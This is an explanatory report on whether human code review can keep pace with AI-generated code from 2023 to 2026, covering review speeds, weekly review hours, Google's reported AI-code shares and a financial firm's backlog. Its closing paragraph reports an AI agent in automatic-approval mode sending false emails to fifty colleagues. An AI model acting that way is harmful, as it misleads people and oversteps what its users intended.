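# AI Output and Human Review Capacity, 2023 to 2026: How Large Is the Gap?

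## What is counted as output, review and review capacity

Since 2022, programmers have used AI systems to write a growing share of their code, and people in other fields have begun to do the same with reports, analyses and scientific papers. Most organisations still want a person to check this work before they rely on it. Whether people can keep up depends on output volume and review capacity. Output volume is how much an AI system, or a person working with one, produces in a given time. Review capacity is the number of hours people have for checking multiplied by the amount they can check properly in an hour. Software is the best place to study both, because programmers have long checked finished work through a formal process called code review, and their tools keep a dated log of it.

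### From a line of code to a release

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes the route a change usually takes. Suppose an online shop shows the wrong delivery date. A developer picks the problem from the team's task list and edits the code on a branch, a separate copy where her mistakes cannot affect anyone else's work. From time to time she describes a group of related edits in a sentence and saves them as a commit, which she or anyone else can later undo. When the fix works, she opens a pull request, a set of proposed changes submitted for review. Other developers read it and ask for changes, and eventually one of them merges it, which means accepting it into the main code. Later the team packages the main code under a version number and ships it as a release.

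Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018) studied the middle part of that route at Google in *Modern Code Review*. A developer first checks their change and the results of automatic checks, then sends it to one or more reviewers, who comment on particular lines. The developer answers each comment with new code or an argument, and a reviewer approves the change. One approval is usually enough, and more than 80% of changes went through at most one round of comments and answers. "Automated review" means that an AI system or another program examines the change, while "review" alone means that a person does.

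This procedure is light by historical standards. *The End of Code Review* (2026) traces formal review to a 1976 IBM paper by Michael Fagan, whose inspections involved planning, preparation, a meeting, rework and follow-up, and could take 3% of a project's total effort. Today's reviewers read code on their own screens when they have time. This is more convenient, but a list of open pull requests lacks the limit that meetings placed on how much code a team could put forward in a week.

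### What review is for

*Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) surveyed 873 programmers at Microsoft about why they review code. The most common first reason was finding defects, named by 44%. Another 39% named code improvements that don't affect correctness, such as making code easier to read. The paper also classified 570 comments from real reviews. Only 14% concerned defects, mostly small logic errors, while 29% proposed code improvements.

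Knowledge mattered more than the survey ranking suggests. All but one of the people Bacchelli and Bird interviewed mentioned, unprompted, learning as a reason for review. An early Google employee told Sadowski and colleagues that the company had introduced review mainly to make developers write code that others could understand, and also to ensure that more than one person knew each piece of it.

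Review also assigns responsibility, since a named person other than the author has vouched for the change. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) cites guidelines from Debian, a volunteer-built operating system, and OWASP, a software security foundation, that require human review of every pull request, partly for this reason. The developer Armin Ronacher similarly argues in his essay *The Final Bottleneck* (2026) that machines cannot carry responsibility, so people have to understand what machines produce.

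*The End of Code Review* takes the opposite position, that coding agents supersede human inspection, and cites reviewers' poor record at catching deep defects. That record supports only part of the conclusion. A program that catches more bugs than a human reviewer can replace the reviewer for that task, but the team would still lack a second person who knows the code and someone accountable for it.

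### Three generations of coding tools

Demirer and colleagues sort the AI coding tools since 2022 by how much they do unsupervised. Autocomplete came first, with GitHub Copilot in June 2022. It suggests the next few lines while the developer types, and she accepts or rejects them. AI agents use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Interactive agents, such as Cursor and Claude Code, spread from early 2025. They edit several files and run tests while the developer watches and approves. In May 2025 GitHub released an autonomous agent, which takes a task from a developer, works on a remote machine and returns a draft pull request. The boundary between interactive and autonomous agents has since blurred, because Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can work either way.

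For review, the important difference is when a person first reads the code. An author using autocomplete has at least seen each suggestion go in, while the reviewer may be the first person to read code from an autonomous agent. In a survey by Newman and colleagues of developers at a large software company, 49% said that authors now fail to explain or justify a change more often than before AI-assisted writing, and 26% said less often.

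### Units of output and their faults

Lines of code are the easiest measure of output to count and probably the worst. Among the early Copilot users in the data of Demirer and colleagues, the average developer changed about 42,000 lines a week before adopting the tool, while the median developer changed about 2,200. Nobody types 42,000 lines in a week, so totals like that come from files that programs generate or from other people's code that a developer copies in whole. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) caps the size of the largest pull requests in its data because a handful of such cases would otherwise outweigh the rest.

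Line counts also mislead in ordinary work. A developer who replaces 500 tangled lines with 50 clear ones has improved the program while making it shorter. Line counts can also overstate output. Demirer and colleagues found that after developers adopted AI tools, lines of code grew many times more than releases did.

Commit counts depend on habit, since one developer may commit every ten minutes and another once a day. Pull requests are closer to what a reviewer handles, but they vary widely in size. More than a tenth of the changes that Sadowski et al. examined at Google touched a single line. Developers can also split one piece of work into three pull requests, which is tempting where managers reward the count. He et al. looked for splitting at a company with a pull request target and did not find it, though they add that their checks cannot measure the value of the extra code. Pull request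 counts also leave out design, meetings and mentoring.

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, about three quarters of an English word. AI companies bill by the token, so the totals are exact, but they are a poor measure of how much people need to review. An agent uses tokens when it rereads files or tries an approach and discards it, and no person needs to look at most of that. At the company that He and colleagues studied, token spending per developer rose about twentyfold over nine months, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold.

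Outside software, the usual unit is a document, such as a scientific paper or a report of a security flaw. A count of papers treats a four-page note and a hundred-page proof alike, although a referee may need a month to check the proof. It also mixes sound work with worthless work, but this matters less when measuring the burden on reviewers, because someone has to read a paper to judge whether it is sound.

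Companies often publish the share of their code that AI writes instead of the volume, and the share doesn't show whether total output has grown. Suppose people used to write V₀ lines a week. If AI only takes over some of that writing, the total stays at V₀ whatever the share. If people write as much as before and AI adds to it, a share *a* implies a total of V₀ / (1 − *a*), which is twice the old volume at 50% and four times at 75%. Reviewers at a company where AI writes 75% of the code could therefore have the same amount to read as before, or four times as much.

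The share also depends on the unit counted. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions (self-contained blocks of code) and estimated that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States. The company studied by He and colleagues labels whole pull requests, and by that measure its AI share reached about 90%. Part of the gap surely reflects a real difference in AI use, but the two numbers are not directly comparable because a labelled pull request can also include code that a person partly wrote.

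### The review load

Review load is the number of hours that a week's output needs for review, divided by the hours available:

L = V / (s × H)

V is the output volume per week, s is the amount one person reviews per hour, and H is the total hours all reviewers have per week. V and s must use the same unit, such as lines or papers. Review capacity is s × H, and L is V divided by that capacity. Reviewers can get through everything if L is at most 1, but above 1 they cannot check everything to the same standard.

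Suppose a team writes 6,000 lines of code a week. Its reviewers read 200 lines an hour and have 40 hours a week between them, so they can review 8,000 lines, and the load L is 0.75. When the team adopts agents, output triples to 18,000 lines, and managers increase review time by half, to 60 hours. Capacity is now 12,000 lines and L is 1.5. The load has doubled because output grew by a factor of 3 and capacity by only 1.5, and 6,000 lines go unread every week. After ten weeks, the reviewers would need five weeks to clear the backlog, even if no new code came in.

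These proportions are plausible. He et al. report a company where pull requests roughly tripled, the number of reviewers grew by half, and the load per reviewer doubled. However, they measured load in pull requests per reviewer, not hours. L would also have doubled only if each reviewer had as much time as before and each pull request took as long to review.

Most estimates of how the load has changed take s as fixed, though it probably isn't, because organisations often publish information about V but seldom about H and hardly ever about s. In the survey by Bacchelli and Bird, 91% of programmers said that unfamiliar files take longer to review, and one tester told them that understanding the code takes up most of the time. If AI-written changes come with worse explanations, s falls while V rises.

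AI tools may have the opposite effect. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 68% of respondents thought AI had made their reviewing faster, while 11% thought it had made it slower. Yet those who used AI reported slightly more trouble keeping up with the volume than those who did not, perhaps because overloaded people are more likely to use it.

Demirer and colleagues build the same limit into an economic model. The usable output of an AI tool is min(*a*, φ*h*), the smaller of what the tool generates, *a*, and what people can review, which is their hours *h* times an hourly rate φ. Here φ corresponds to s. Once *a* exceeds φ*h*, that is, when L passes 1, further AI output adds nothing. The model assumes that unreviewed code is useless, but in practice a team can merge code that nobody has read, and the excess then reaches users.

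### What gives way when the load passes 1

The invented team let its changes wait, which preserves the standard of review. But *The Final Bottleneck* describes how the main code keeps changing in the meantime, until many of the waiting pull requests no longer fit it. To avoid this, a team has to change one of the terms in the formula.

- It can merge some changes without any person looking at them. Review coverage, the share of items that any person reviewed, then falls.
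- It can read less closely, which raises s on paper and lowers review depth.
- It can move people from writing into reviewing, which raises H.
- It can hand part of V to automated review.

Ronacher adds the option of refusing work before it reaches review. The open-source project Pi automatically closes pull requests from contributors who are not already trusted. Companies can hardly do that to their own staff. At the company studied by He and colleagues, review waiting times, coverage, depth, the number of reviewers and the use of automated review all changed in little more than a year.

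An outsider can measure some of this from ordinary project records. GitHub, the website where most developers share code, records when each pull request is opened, reviewed and merged, so waiting time can be calculated from those dates. Measuring coverage takes more care because automated accounts leave entries that look like reviews. Such accounts made up about 38% of the entries in the data He and colleagues studied. These entries also reveal automated review, except where a developer pastes an AI system's comment under her own name, as 13% of respondents told Newman and colleagues they do. The records also show the number of reviewers, but not the hours they spent.

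The depth of a review is hard to measure. A silent approval (a human approval with no written comment) may follow half an hour of careful reading that found no problems, or no reading at all. Google's internal tool logs every time a developer opens a change, which let Sadowski and colleagues estimate the time spent. The GitHub history used by He and colleagues includes comments and review decisions, but doesn't show who read a change without responding. Review records also miss conversations held elsewhere. *Code Reviewing in the Trenches* (2019) found that Microsoft engineers take contentious points to a whiteboard, a call or a chat. Coverage figures therefore err in both directions, because they miss people who read without responding and include people who approved without reading.

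The remaining option is to ask the reviewers. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 47% said they now fall short of their intended thoroughness more often than before AI-assisted writing, and 19% said less often. The respondents all came from one company, and about 9% of those invited replied. Developers who feel overwhelmed may have been more likely to reply.

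## How much a person can review: measured speeds and weekly hours

Before AI wrote much code, researchers measured how fast people review code and how many hours a week they spend on it. Their figures allow a rough estimate of how much one engineer can review in a week.

### Speed and the share of defects found

The oldest figures come from IBM. In 1976 Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* gave inspection rates for systems code, such as an operating system. Each team member first studied the code alone, at about 125 lines an hour. Then the team, usually four people, went through it together at about 150 lines an hour, with one member explaining the logic aloud while the others looked for errors. Counting both steps, each person covers about 68 lines an hour. Because all four review the same code, the team covers about 17 lines per person-hour. Fagan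 called these rates conservative and meant them as a starting point for schedules.

Inspectors of ordinary business software went several times faster. At the insurer Aetna in 1975, two programmers wrote a program of 4,439 statements, and teams of three to five people inspected it. They covered 709 statements an hour when reading the code individually and 539 in the meeting. Inspections of the design and the code together caught 82% of all the errors found up to six months into actual use, and tests of the individual parts caught the rest. But this was one program, and Fagan didn't try different speeds on the same code, so we can't tell how many more errors the teams would have missed by going faster.

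A later study at Cisco, the network equipment maker, did compare speeds. Smart Bear, which sold Cisco its review tool, summarised the results in *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, published by AgileConnection. Over ten months ending in May 2006, 50 developers of a teleconferencing product reviewed every change to it, which came to 2,500 reviews and 3.2 million lines, while the tool recorded their time. Smart Bear concluded that nobody should review more than 200 to 400 lines at once, and advised keeping the speed under 300 to 500 lines an hour. It thought a reviewer going faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all.

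According to *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, a reader's notes on the full study, Smart Bear did not trust the defect counts in its own database, so it picked 300 reviews at random and read the discussions. It counted as a defect any code change that would not have happened without the review. On average, reviews found 32 defects per 1,000 lines, although 61% found none. Reviewers who read fewer than 400 lines an hour found more defects per line than average. Above 450 lines an hour, they found fewer than average in 87% of cases.

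Smart Bear also reported that reviewers found roughly 15 defects an hour, whatever the size of the review. At that rate, the number found per 1,000 lines drops below 32 once the reader passes about 470 lines an hour, and someone who reads twice as fast finds half as many per line. The lower numbers above 450 lines an hour could therefore reflect the time it takes to find each defect rather than a collapse in attention at that speed. Some of the fast reviews may also have been of easy code with few defects, which the study could not rule out.

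Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of data, covering 371 and 246 programs, from the Personal Software Process, in which programmers log their time and defects and review their own work. Review speed affected the share of defects caught even after the researchers accounted for each developer's ability. At 200 lines an hour or less, reviewers caught more than half of the defects in code and nearly two thirds of those in designs. A colleague who first has to work out what the code is for may well need longer than these programmers, who were checking their own work.

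Based on these studies, 200 to 400 lines an hour is a fair range for careful review. Kemerer and Paulk recommended the lower rate, and Cisco's reviewers did better than average when they stayed below the upper one. Fagan's teams would have considered both rates too fast for reviewing an operating system.

These review speeds are all much slower than ordinary reading. The psychologist Marc Brysbaert estimated in 2019 that adults silently read English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, or roughly 14,300 an hour. Even at a generous ten words per line of code, a reviewer who covers 400 lines an hour reads only 4,000 words, less than a third as many.

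### Weekly hours before AI

The best figure for hours comes from Google's tools. Sadowski and colleagues tracked developers for five weeks from October 2016 and added up the time they spent on other people's unfinished changes. A session ended when more than ten minutes passed without a click or comment. The average was 3.2 hours a week and the median was 2.6. The method probably misses some work, such as when a reviewer studies a difficult file for 15 minutes without clicking or commenting.

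The same paper quotes 6.4 hours a week for open-source developers, twice Google's average, but that number is self-reported. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015), written at Microsoft, says developers spend six hours a week reviewing. This is weak evidence about Microsoft because the cited source is a 2013 survey by Amiangshu Bosu and Jeffrey Carver, which is probably also the source of the open-source figure. A study that Greiler describes in an article on Microsoft's practices is a better guide to habits there. In that study, 36% of developers said they reviewed code several times a day and another 39% at least once a day.

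The changes Google's developers reviewed were also small, with a median length of 24 lines, and the median developer reviewed four a week. Typical changes in open-source projects were about as small, at 11 to 32 lines. Medians at other companies ranged from 44 lines at the chipmaker AMD to 263 at the telecoms company Lucent, with three Microsoft products in between.

Dividing 2.6 hours by four changes gives 39 minutes per change. For a 24-line change, that is fewer than 40 lines an hour, far below 200. Dividing medians this way isn't really valid, since a few large changes may take up much of the time. Still, the result suggests that reviewers spend a good part of their time on work that a line count leaves out, such as reading the surrounding code and discussing the change with its author.

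### Does AI-written code take longer to review?

All of these measurements predate AI coding tools, and the newer evidence is less direct. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found that review times rose after companies adopted AI agents. The study compared whole companies, so its result doesn't separate any extra difficulty of reviewing AI-written code from the effects of having more code to review.

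Surveys suggest the same, with some caveats. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that…* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a poll of 377 engineers and managers in the United States and Europe, paid for by CodeRabbit, which sells automated review. Since adopting AI, 38% had seen review cycles slow down and 25% had seen them speed up. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. In a separate survey by the software company BairesDev, which Kerner also cites, 67% of developers said they spend more time reviewing AI-generated code than a year earlier. But they would say this even if each line took as long to review as before, because there is more AI-generated code. In contrast, most of the developers Newman and colleagues surveyed thought AI had made their own reviewing faster.

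The Cisco data gives one reason to expect slower reviews of AI-written code. In about 15% of the reviews, the author had added notes explaining the change, and reviewers found hardly any defects. Smart Bear checked 300 of these reviews and concluded that authors had caught their own mistakes while writing the notes, which saved the reviewers time. The reader who took notes on the study suspected instead that the explanations had made the reviewers less careful. If Smart Bear is right, reviewers don't save this time on AI-written code unless the person submitting it has gone through it first. An agent can write the notes too, but then that person may not have gone through the code.

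None of this provides a replacement for the figure of 200 to 400 lines an hour. If AI-written code took 50% longer to review, the range would fall to about 130 to 270 lines an hour.

### A weekly budget for one engineer

Multiplying the hours by the speeds gives the number of lines that one engineer can review carefully in a week.

| Hours of review a week | At 200 lines an hour | At 400 lines an hour |
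|---|---|---|
| 2.6 (Google, median) | 520 | 1,040 |
| 3.2 (Google, average) | 640 | 1,280 |
| 6.4 (open source, self-reported) | 1,280 | 2,560 |

The budget is therefore between 500 and 2,600 lines, with about 1,000 as a reasonable middle figure. If every change needs one reviewer, engineers have to review on average as much as they write. This looks easy at Google, where the median author submitted about three changes a week, or some 70 lines at 24 lines per change. But in the data of Demirer and colleagues, the median early Copilot user changed about 2,200 lines a week before adopting the tool, more than all but one of the budgets in the table. Some of those lines were surely deletions or generated files that need little reading, but even before AI arrived, some teams could not have reviewed everything carefully.

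A team's review capacity also depends on how many reviewers each change needs. Google usually requires one, while earlier research on other companies and open-source projects found that two was normal. At 1,000 lines per engineer per week, a team of ten can review 10,000 lines a week with one reviewer per change, but only 5,000 with two.

Weekly hours affect the result in the table more than speed does, because they vary by a factor of 2.5 and speed by a factor of 2. Hours also have much more room to grow. Fagan advised inspectors to work for no more than two hours at a time, because they find fewer errors after that, but he allowed two such sessions a day. An engineer who kept to that limit could review for 20 hours a week, or 4,000 to 8,000 lines, but this would take up half the working week. Speed can't increase as much because, according to the Cisco evidence, people who read much faster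 than 400 lines an hour find fewer defects per line.

Extra review hours are most useful when the reviewers know the code. At Microsoft, Czerwonka and colleagues found that developers considered 33% of a reviewer's comments useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the program. By the reviewer's third review of the same part, the figure was about 67%. A company that moves engineers into reviewing therefore gets less useful feedback at first than the table implies, though the engineers learn quickly.

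### The financial firm with a million-line backlog

In April 2026 The New York Times reported a case in which output grew far beyond any such budget. According to the article, reprinted as The Star's *The Big Bang* (2026), a financial services company began using the coding tool Cursor and went from 25,000 lines of code a month to 250,000, and a million lines piled up waiting for review. The figures come from Joni Klippert, chief executive of StackHawk, a security company that was working with the firm. She did not name the firm, and her company has an interest in the problem. The numbers are also suspiciously round, and the article doesn't explain what counted as a line. They are at least consistent with each other, since if reviewers had kept clearing 25,000 lines a month, the other 225,000 would have added up to a million in about four and a half months.

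At 200 to 400 lines an hour, the monthly work changes as follows:

- Before Cursor, 25,000 lines needed about 63 to 125 hours of review.
- Afterwards, 250,000 lines needed 625 to 1,250 hours.
- The backlog alone would take 2,500 to 5,000 hours.

An engineer who reviews for 3.2 hours a week, Google's average, has about 14 review hours a month. The firm would once have needed 5 to 9 such engineers to keep up, and now needs 45 to 90. The article doesn't give the number of engineers, but it mentions that a programmer might once have written a few dozen lines of well-checked code a day. At about 1,000 lines a month each, 25 people would have produced the original 25,000. On these assumptions, they would have had about 350 hours a month for review, and the review load would have risen from 0.2–0.4 times the available hours to 2–4 times.

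If some people spent half their working time on review, or 20 hours a week, 7 to 14 of them could keep up with the new output, although the backlog would still take one of them two and a half to five years. Firms may not be able to find such people. Joe Sullivan, who advises a venture capital firm, told the Times that the large companies he works with would each hire five to ten more application security engineers, the specialists who check code for risks, if they could. He thinks there aren't enough of them in the world to meet the needs of American companies alone.

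### Whether anyone reviews at these speeds

The shortage of hours calculated here may never have mattered if hardly anyone reviews every line at inspection speed, and there is good evidence that hardly anyone does. Paulk (2005), in *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality*, observed that teams may hold reviews consistently and still read faster than the recommended rate. At Cisco, 2,500 reviews covered 3.2 million lines, an average of 1,280 lines each. That is more than three times the maximum that Smart Bear later recommended, though a few enormous changes may account for much of it. Harjot Gill, the chief executive of CodeRabbit, said that "people skim". In the survey that Kerner reported, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, but 58% said they understand the intent of such code and not every detail.

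The objection does weaken the absolute figures. The 1,250 hours a month is not a reliable estimate of the time the financial firm would have spent on review, and its reviewers may never have spent 63 hours on the original 25,000 lines. Much code is also repetitive enough to need only a glance.

Review time grows tenfold at any constant reading speed. Even reviewers who skim at 1,000 lines an hour would have needed 25 hours a month before and 250 afterwards. To review the new volume in the same hours, someone who used to read 200 lines an hour would have to read 2,000, twice the speed at which Smart Bear doubted that a reviewer was looking at the code at all. A team that was already skimming has even less room to speed up.

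Reading some code closely and the rest hardly at all is sensible only if reviewers can tell which code needs close reading. In the same survey, 68% said that reviewers do not consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny, and only 18% said that reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the rest of the system.

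## Google: the reported share of code written by AI

Researchers measured the review hours of Google's developers before AI arrived, and Google's executives have regularly reported the share of its new code that AI writes. These figures can help test whether output has outgrown review, but turning the share into a volume takes some guesswork.

### From 3% of characters to 75% of new code

Google engineers published the first figure in July 2022. *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity* (Tabachnyk and Nikolov, 2022) reported that 3% of new code, measured in characters, came from autocomplete suggestions that developers had accepted. The average accepted single-line suggestion was 21 characters long. More than 10,000 Google developers had used the tool, and they took 6% less time between one build or test of their code and the next than a control group did.

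Two years later the share was 50%. *AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) calculates it by dividing the number of characters accepted from AI suggestions by the sum of those characters and the ones developers typed by hand. The formula leaves out pasted text.

From then on the figures came from executives, mostly speaking to investors. In October 2024 Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, said that "more than a quarter of all new code" was "generated by AI, then reviewed and accepted by engineers", as Al-Sibai quoted him in *Yearn To Code*. Six months later, on Alphabet's *2025 Q1 Earnings Call* (2025), he described the earlier figure differently, saying that "25% of code that's checked in [merged] involves people accepting AI-suggested solutions", and that the share was now "well over 30%".

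Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, put the share at "nearly half of all code" on the company's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* in October 2025. On the *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, in February 2026, she said that coding agents wrote about 50% of Google's code and that its engineers then reviewed it.

The highest figure is from 22 April 2026, when Pichai announced that 75% of new code was "AI-generated and approved by engineers", up from 50% the previous autumn (Kanchwala, 2026, *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*). He gave investors no new share that July (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*), and EconoTimes was still using the April figure on 21 October (2026, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*).

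The jump from about 50% in February to 75% in April looks very steep. Ashkenazi may have been repeating the autumn figure, since she introduced the subject as something Pichai had mentioned before. Or she may have meant only the code that agents wrote, excluding the autocomplete suggestions that developers accepted.

### What Google counts

The figures of 50% for June 2024 and a little over 25% for October measure different things. The June formula covers only what developers type or accept in the editor, while Pichai's October figure covers all new code. AI's share almost certainly didn't fall between the two dates.

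Suppose a developer types 100 characters, accepts 100 from the AI and pastes 200 from another file. The AI share is 50% by the June formula, but the AI wrote only 25% of the text she added. She may also delete or rewrite some of the accepted text before she merges the change. Either the pasting or the edits would make the AI's share of merged code lower than its share by the June formula. This explanation is a guess, because Pichai gave his figure without a formula.

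His April 2025 wording is even more ambiguous. Code that "involves" accepting a suggestion could mean just the accepted characters, or every line of a change in which the developer accepted at least one suggestion. A 100-line change with one accepted line would count as one line by the first definition and 100 by the second. By February 2026 Ashkenazi was describing code that agents had written, which is different again. The share has surely risen a lot since 2024, but the 25%, 50% and 75% figures may not measure the same thing.

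"Approved by engineers" is ambiguous too. The engineer could be the developer who accepts a suggestion while writing code or a colleague who approves the finished change in code review. *The Pulse #113*, from the software engineering newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, read Pichai's 2024 wording the second way, to mean that no AI-written code reaches users without human review. This fits the procedure that Sadowski and colleagues described at Google, where a change normally needs one reviewer's approval. But Pichai's April 2025 paraphrase was about people accepting suggestions, which developers do as they write code.

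The distinction hardly mattered with autocomplete, because a colleague would review the change anyway. When an agent writes the code, the engineer who assigned the task might count as the author, who still needs a reviewer, or as the reviewer. If the engineer counts as the reviewer, only one person has to look at the code, where Google used to have two.

### From a share to a volume

The earlier formula for the total, V₀ / (1 − *a*), assumed that people still write as much by hand as they did before AI. If they now write *h* times that amount, the total, as a multiple of the old volume, is

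T = h / (1 − a)

Google has published *a* but neither *h* nor T. Two simple assumptions give a range for both. The first is that people write as much code by hand as before (*h* = 1) and all AI-written code is additional. The second is that AI only replaces typing, so T stays at 1 and *h* falls.

| Date | AI share | Total code if AI's code is all extra | Hand-written code if AI only replaces typing |
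|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 25% | 1.33 | 0.75 |
| April 2025 | 30% | 1.43 | 0.70 |
| Autumn 2025 | 50% | 2 | 0.50 |
| April 2026 | 75% | 4 | 0.25 |

The first assumption, that people type as much code as before, gets harder to believe as the AI share rises. Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, has predicted that AI will write 95% of code within five years, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. Under that assumption, a 95% share would mean 20 times the old volume, and at 100% the formula has no answer. Engineers who direct agents type less, which raises the AI share even when the total stays flat. Google's engineers could have taken the share from 50% to 75% by halving their own typing and having agents write that code instead.

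When the share is high, a small error in it also has a larger effect on the implied total. Under the first assumption, a share of 73% implies a total of 3.7 times the pre-AI volume, and a share of 77% implies 4.3 times. A change of definition that moved the share by those four points would change the total by about 0.6 times the pre-AI volume.

### Google's statements on speed

The second assumption is probably wrong too, because Google says its engineers get more done. Ashkenazi told investors in February 2026 that AI helps them "do more, move faster with the current footprint", which presumably means without many more people. The best number is Google's estimate that AI had raised engineering velocity by 10%, which Pichai gave on the Lex Fridman Podcast in June 2025 (*Transcript for Sundar Pichai*). He said that about 30% of code used AI suggestions, but that velocity was the most important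 measure.

If the volume of code also rose by 10%, the formula gives *h* = 0.77. AI would then have written 0.33 units of code, of which 0.23 replaced typing and only 0.10 was extra. That is much closer to replacement than to the 43% growth in the table. This estimate is weak because it treats velocity as volume. Demirer and colleagues found that lines of code grew far more than releases after developers adopted AI tools, so Google's code may have grown by more than 10%.

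Evidence from outside Google supports the same conclusion for that period. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) cites an estimate by Daniotti and colleagues that AI wrote 29–30% of American developers' Python functions on GitHub by the end of 2024, and that adopting AI was associated with a 3.6% increase in quarterly code contributions. If all the AI-written functions had been additional output, one would expect an increase of around 40%. Functions and contributions are again different units, since a single contribution can contain any amount of code.

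AI can write code without saving time. EconoTimes describes an experiment by the research group Model Evaluation & Threat Research with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI tools from early 2025. In a February 2026 follow-up, the group saw tentative signs that developers worked faster with newer tools.

All these figures predate Google's shift to agents, and its later claims about speed are far larger but concern single projects:

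- Google used AI to convert 32-bit integers to 64-bit ones across its code. DX's *How Google is accelerating code migrations with AI*, from a company that sells developer-productivity tools, says AI generated 70% of the changes and halved the time of a job that had taken two years by hand.
- Another complex migration went six times faster than would have been possible a year earlier, by the account in The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*.
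- In July 2026 Pichai said a team working on the Chrome browser was on track to finish two years of work in three months, or eight times faster.

Projects like these have a roughly fixed amount of code to change, so AI shortens the work without adding much to the total. But for reviewers, the weekly volume matters more than the total. If the Chrome team's plan needs the same changes as before, its reviewers will get two years' worth in three months, or eight times as much per week.

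The integer migration also shows that AI's share of changes can be a poor guide to how much output grows. With 70% of the changes from AI, the first assumption would predict 3.3 times the old weekly output, but the team's output only about doubled. These speeds can't be extended to the whole company, because executives choose their best examples and migrations, which repeat similar edits many times, suit AI. For Google as a whole, Pichai (2026), in *Q1 2026 earnings call*, said only that engineers were "building at a faster velocity".

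### What other companies report

Other companies' shares are also hard to interpret. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in April 2025 that AI wrote 20% to 30% of the code in some projects, according to TechSpot. Those projects may have been ones where AI worked well, so his figure is hard to compare with Google's company-wide 30% at the time.

Meta's target is for 65% of its engineers to use AI for more than 75% of the code they commit in 2026, according to *Google CEO Says 75% of New Code Is AI-Generated*. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) describes Meta as aiming for levels similar to Google's. But if all engineers committed equal amounts of code and the other 35% didn't use AI at all, Meta could reach its target with a company-wide share of just under 50%. Using AI for a piece of code is also a looser standard than having AI write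 it. And the target gives engineers a reason to use AI where they otherwise wouldn't, which raises the share without necessarily raising output.

Snap reported that AI generates 65% of its new code, and the same article says this reportedly led the company to adjust its planned headcount. A company that uses AI's productivity gains to reduce its staff may produce no more code than before but have fewer people to review it, which would leave each reviewer with more work.

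### Surveys and independent estimates

The companies above build or sell AI products, so they have an interest in reporting high numbers. The estimate by Daniotti and colleagues is the best check on those numbers because it comes from the code itself. They ran a classifier on 80 million contributions by 200,000 developers and estimated an AI-written share of about 30% for December 2024. This is close to the share Google reported in October 2024, which makes Google's figure plausible but doesn't confirm it. Public Python projects differ from Google's private code, and the classifier will miss some AI-written functions and wrongly flag some human-written ones.

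Surveys give higher figures for later dates. Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, asked developers what share of their 2025 code AI had generated or significantly assisted. EconoTimes reports that the 979 answers averaged 42%. Everyone in the survey had used AI at work in the past year, so the average excludes developers who write all their code by hand. "Significantly assisted" also includes code that a developer mostly wrote.

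A survey for New Relic, which sells software for monitoring programs, covered 200 American technology managers at larger companies that already used AI for software. Two thirds of them estimated that AI generated or significantly refactored (restructured without changing what it does) between 51% and 75% of their organisation's weekly code. Most people would struggle to estimate that share accurately even for their own code, let alone for a whole organisation's.

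Rapid growth in AI use between the end of 2024 and the spring of 2026 probably accounts for much of the gap between 30% and 75%. The rest comes from differences in whom each source includes and whether it counts help from AI as authorship. EconoTimes rightly warns against averaging the figures into a share for the industry.

### Review as the slow step

Chandra and Tabachnyk of Google wrote in 2024 that "the code author increasingly becomes a reviewer", and that Google had to balance this extra checking against the value of the AI's suggestions. Developers accepted 37% of the suggestions that stayed on screen for more than three quarters of a second. The share of code written by AI doesn't include the work of reading the suggestions they passed over.

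By 2026 the problem also affected people reviewing finished work. In *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, Boonstra (2026) describes a case from her team in Google's Office of the CTO. After days of work with an agent, she had a pull request too large for any one reviewer to understand. The team tried to split it, but the first part couldn't merge without the second, which needed the third, which was waiting for a reviewer in another time zone. Meanwhile, colleagues changed the same files. By the end of the week, the main code was broken and nobody could test the whole.

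Boonstra concludes that the slow step has moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. She mentions an agent producing a thousand lines by lunchtime. A careful reviewer who reads 200 to 400 lines an hour needs two and a half to five hours to review that much code, about as long as Google's developers used to spend on review in a week.

In response, the team made AI-generated tests mandatory, and reviewers stopped commenting on the style of disposable code that agents had written. Every pull request now comes with an AI-generated summary of its changes, what they could break and how risky they are. Reviewers in distant time zones can approve a change on condition that it passes its tests, which avoids a 12-hour wait. These measures are sensible, but most of them save time by shifting checks from people to programs. The summary helps only if it identifies the risky parts, and a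 reviewer who trusts it may skip the rest.

She also reports "approval fatigue", in which developers who face a constant stream of small requests from agents start to click "Approve" by reflex. Code that passes this way still counts as approved by an engineer. Dropping the requests is also risky, as Boonstra found when an agent in automatic-approval mode sent false emails to fifty colleagues.

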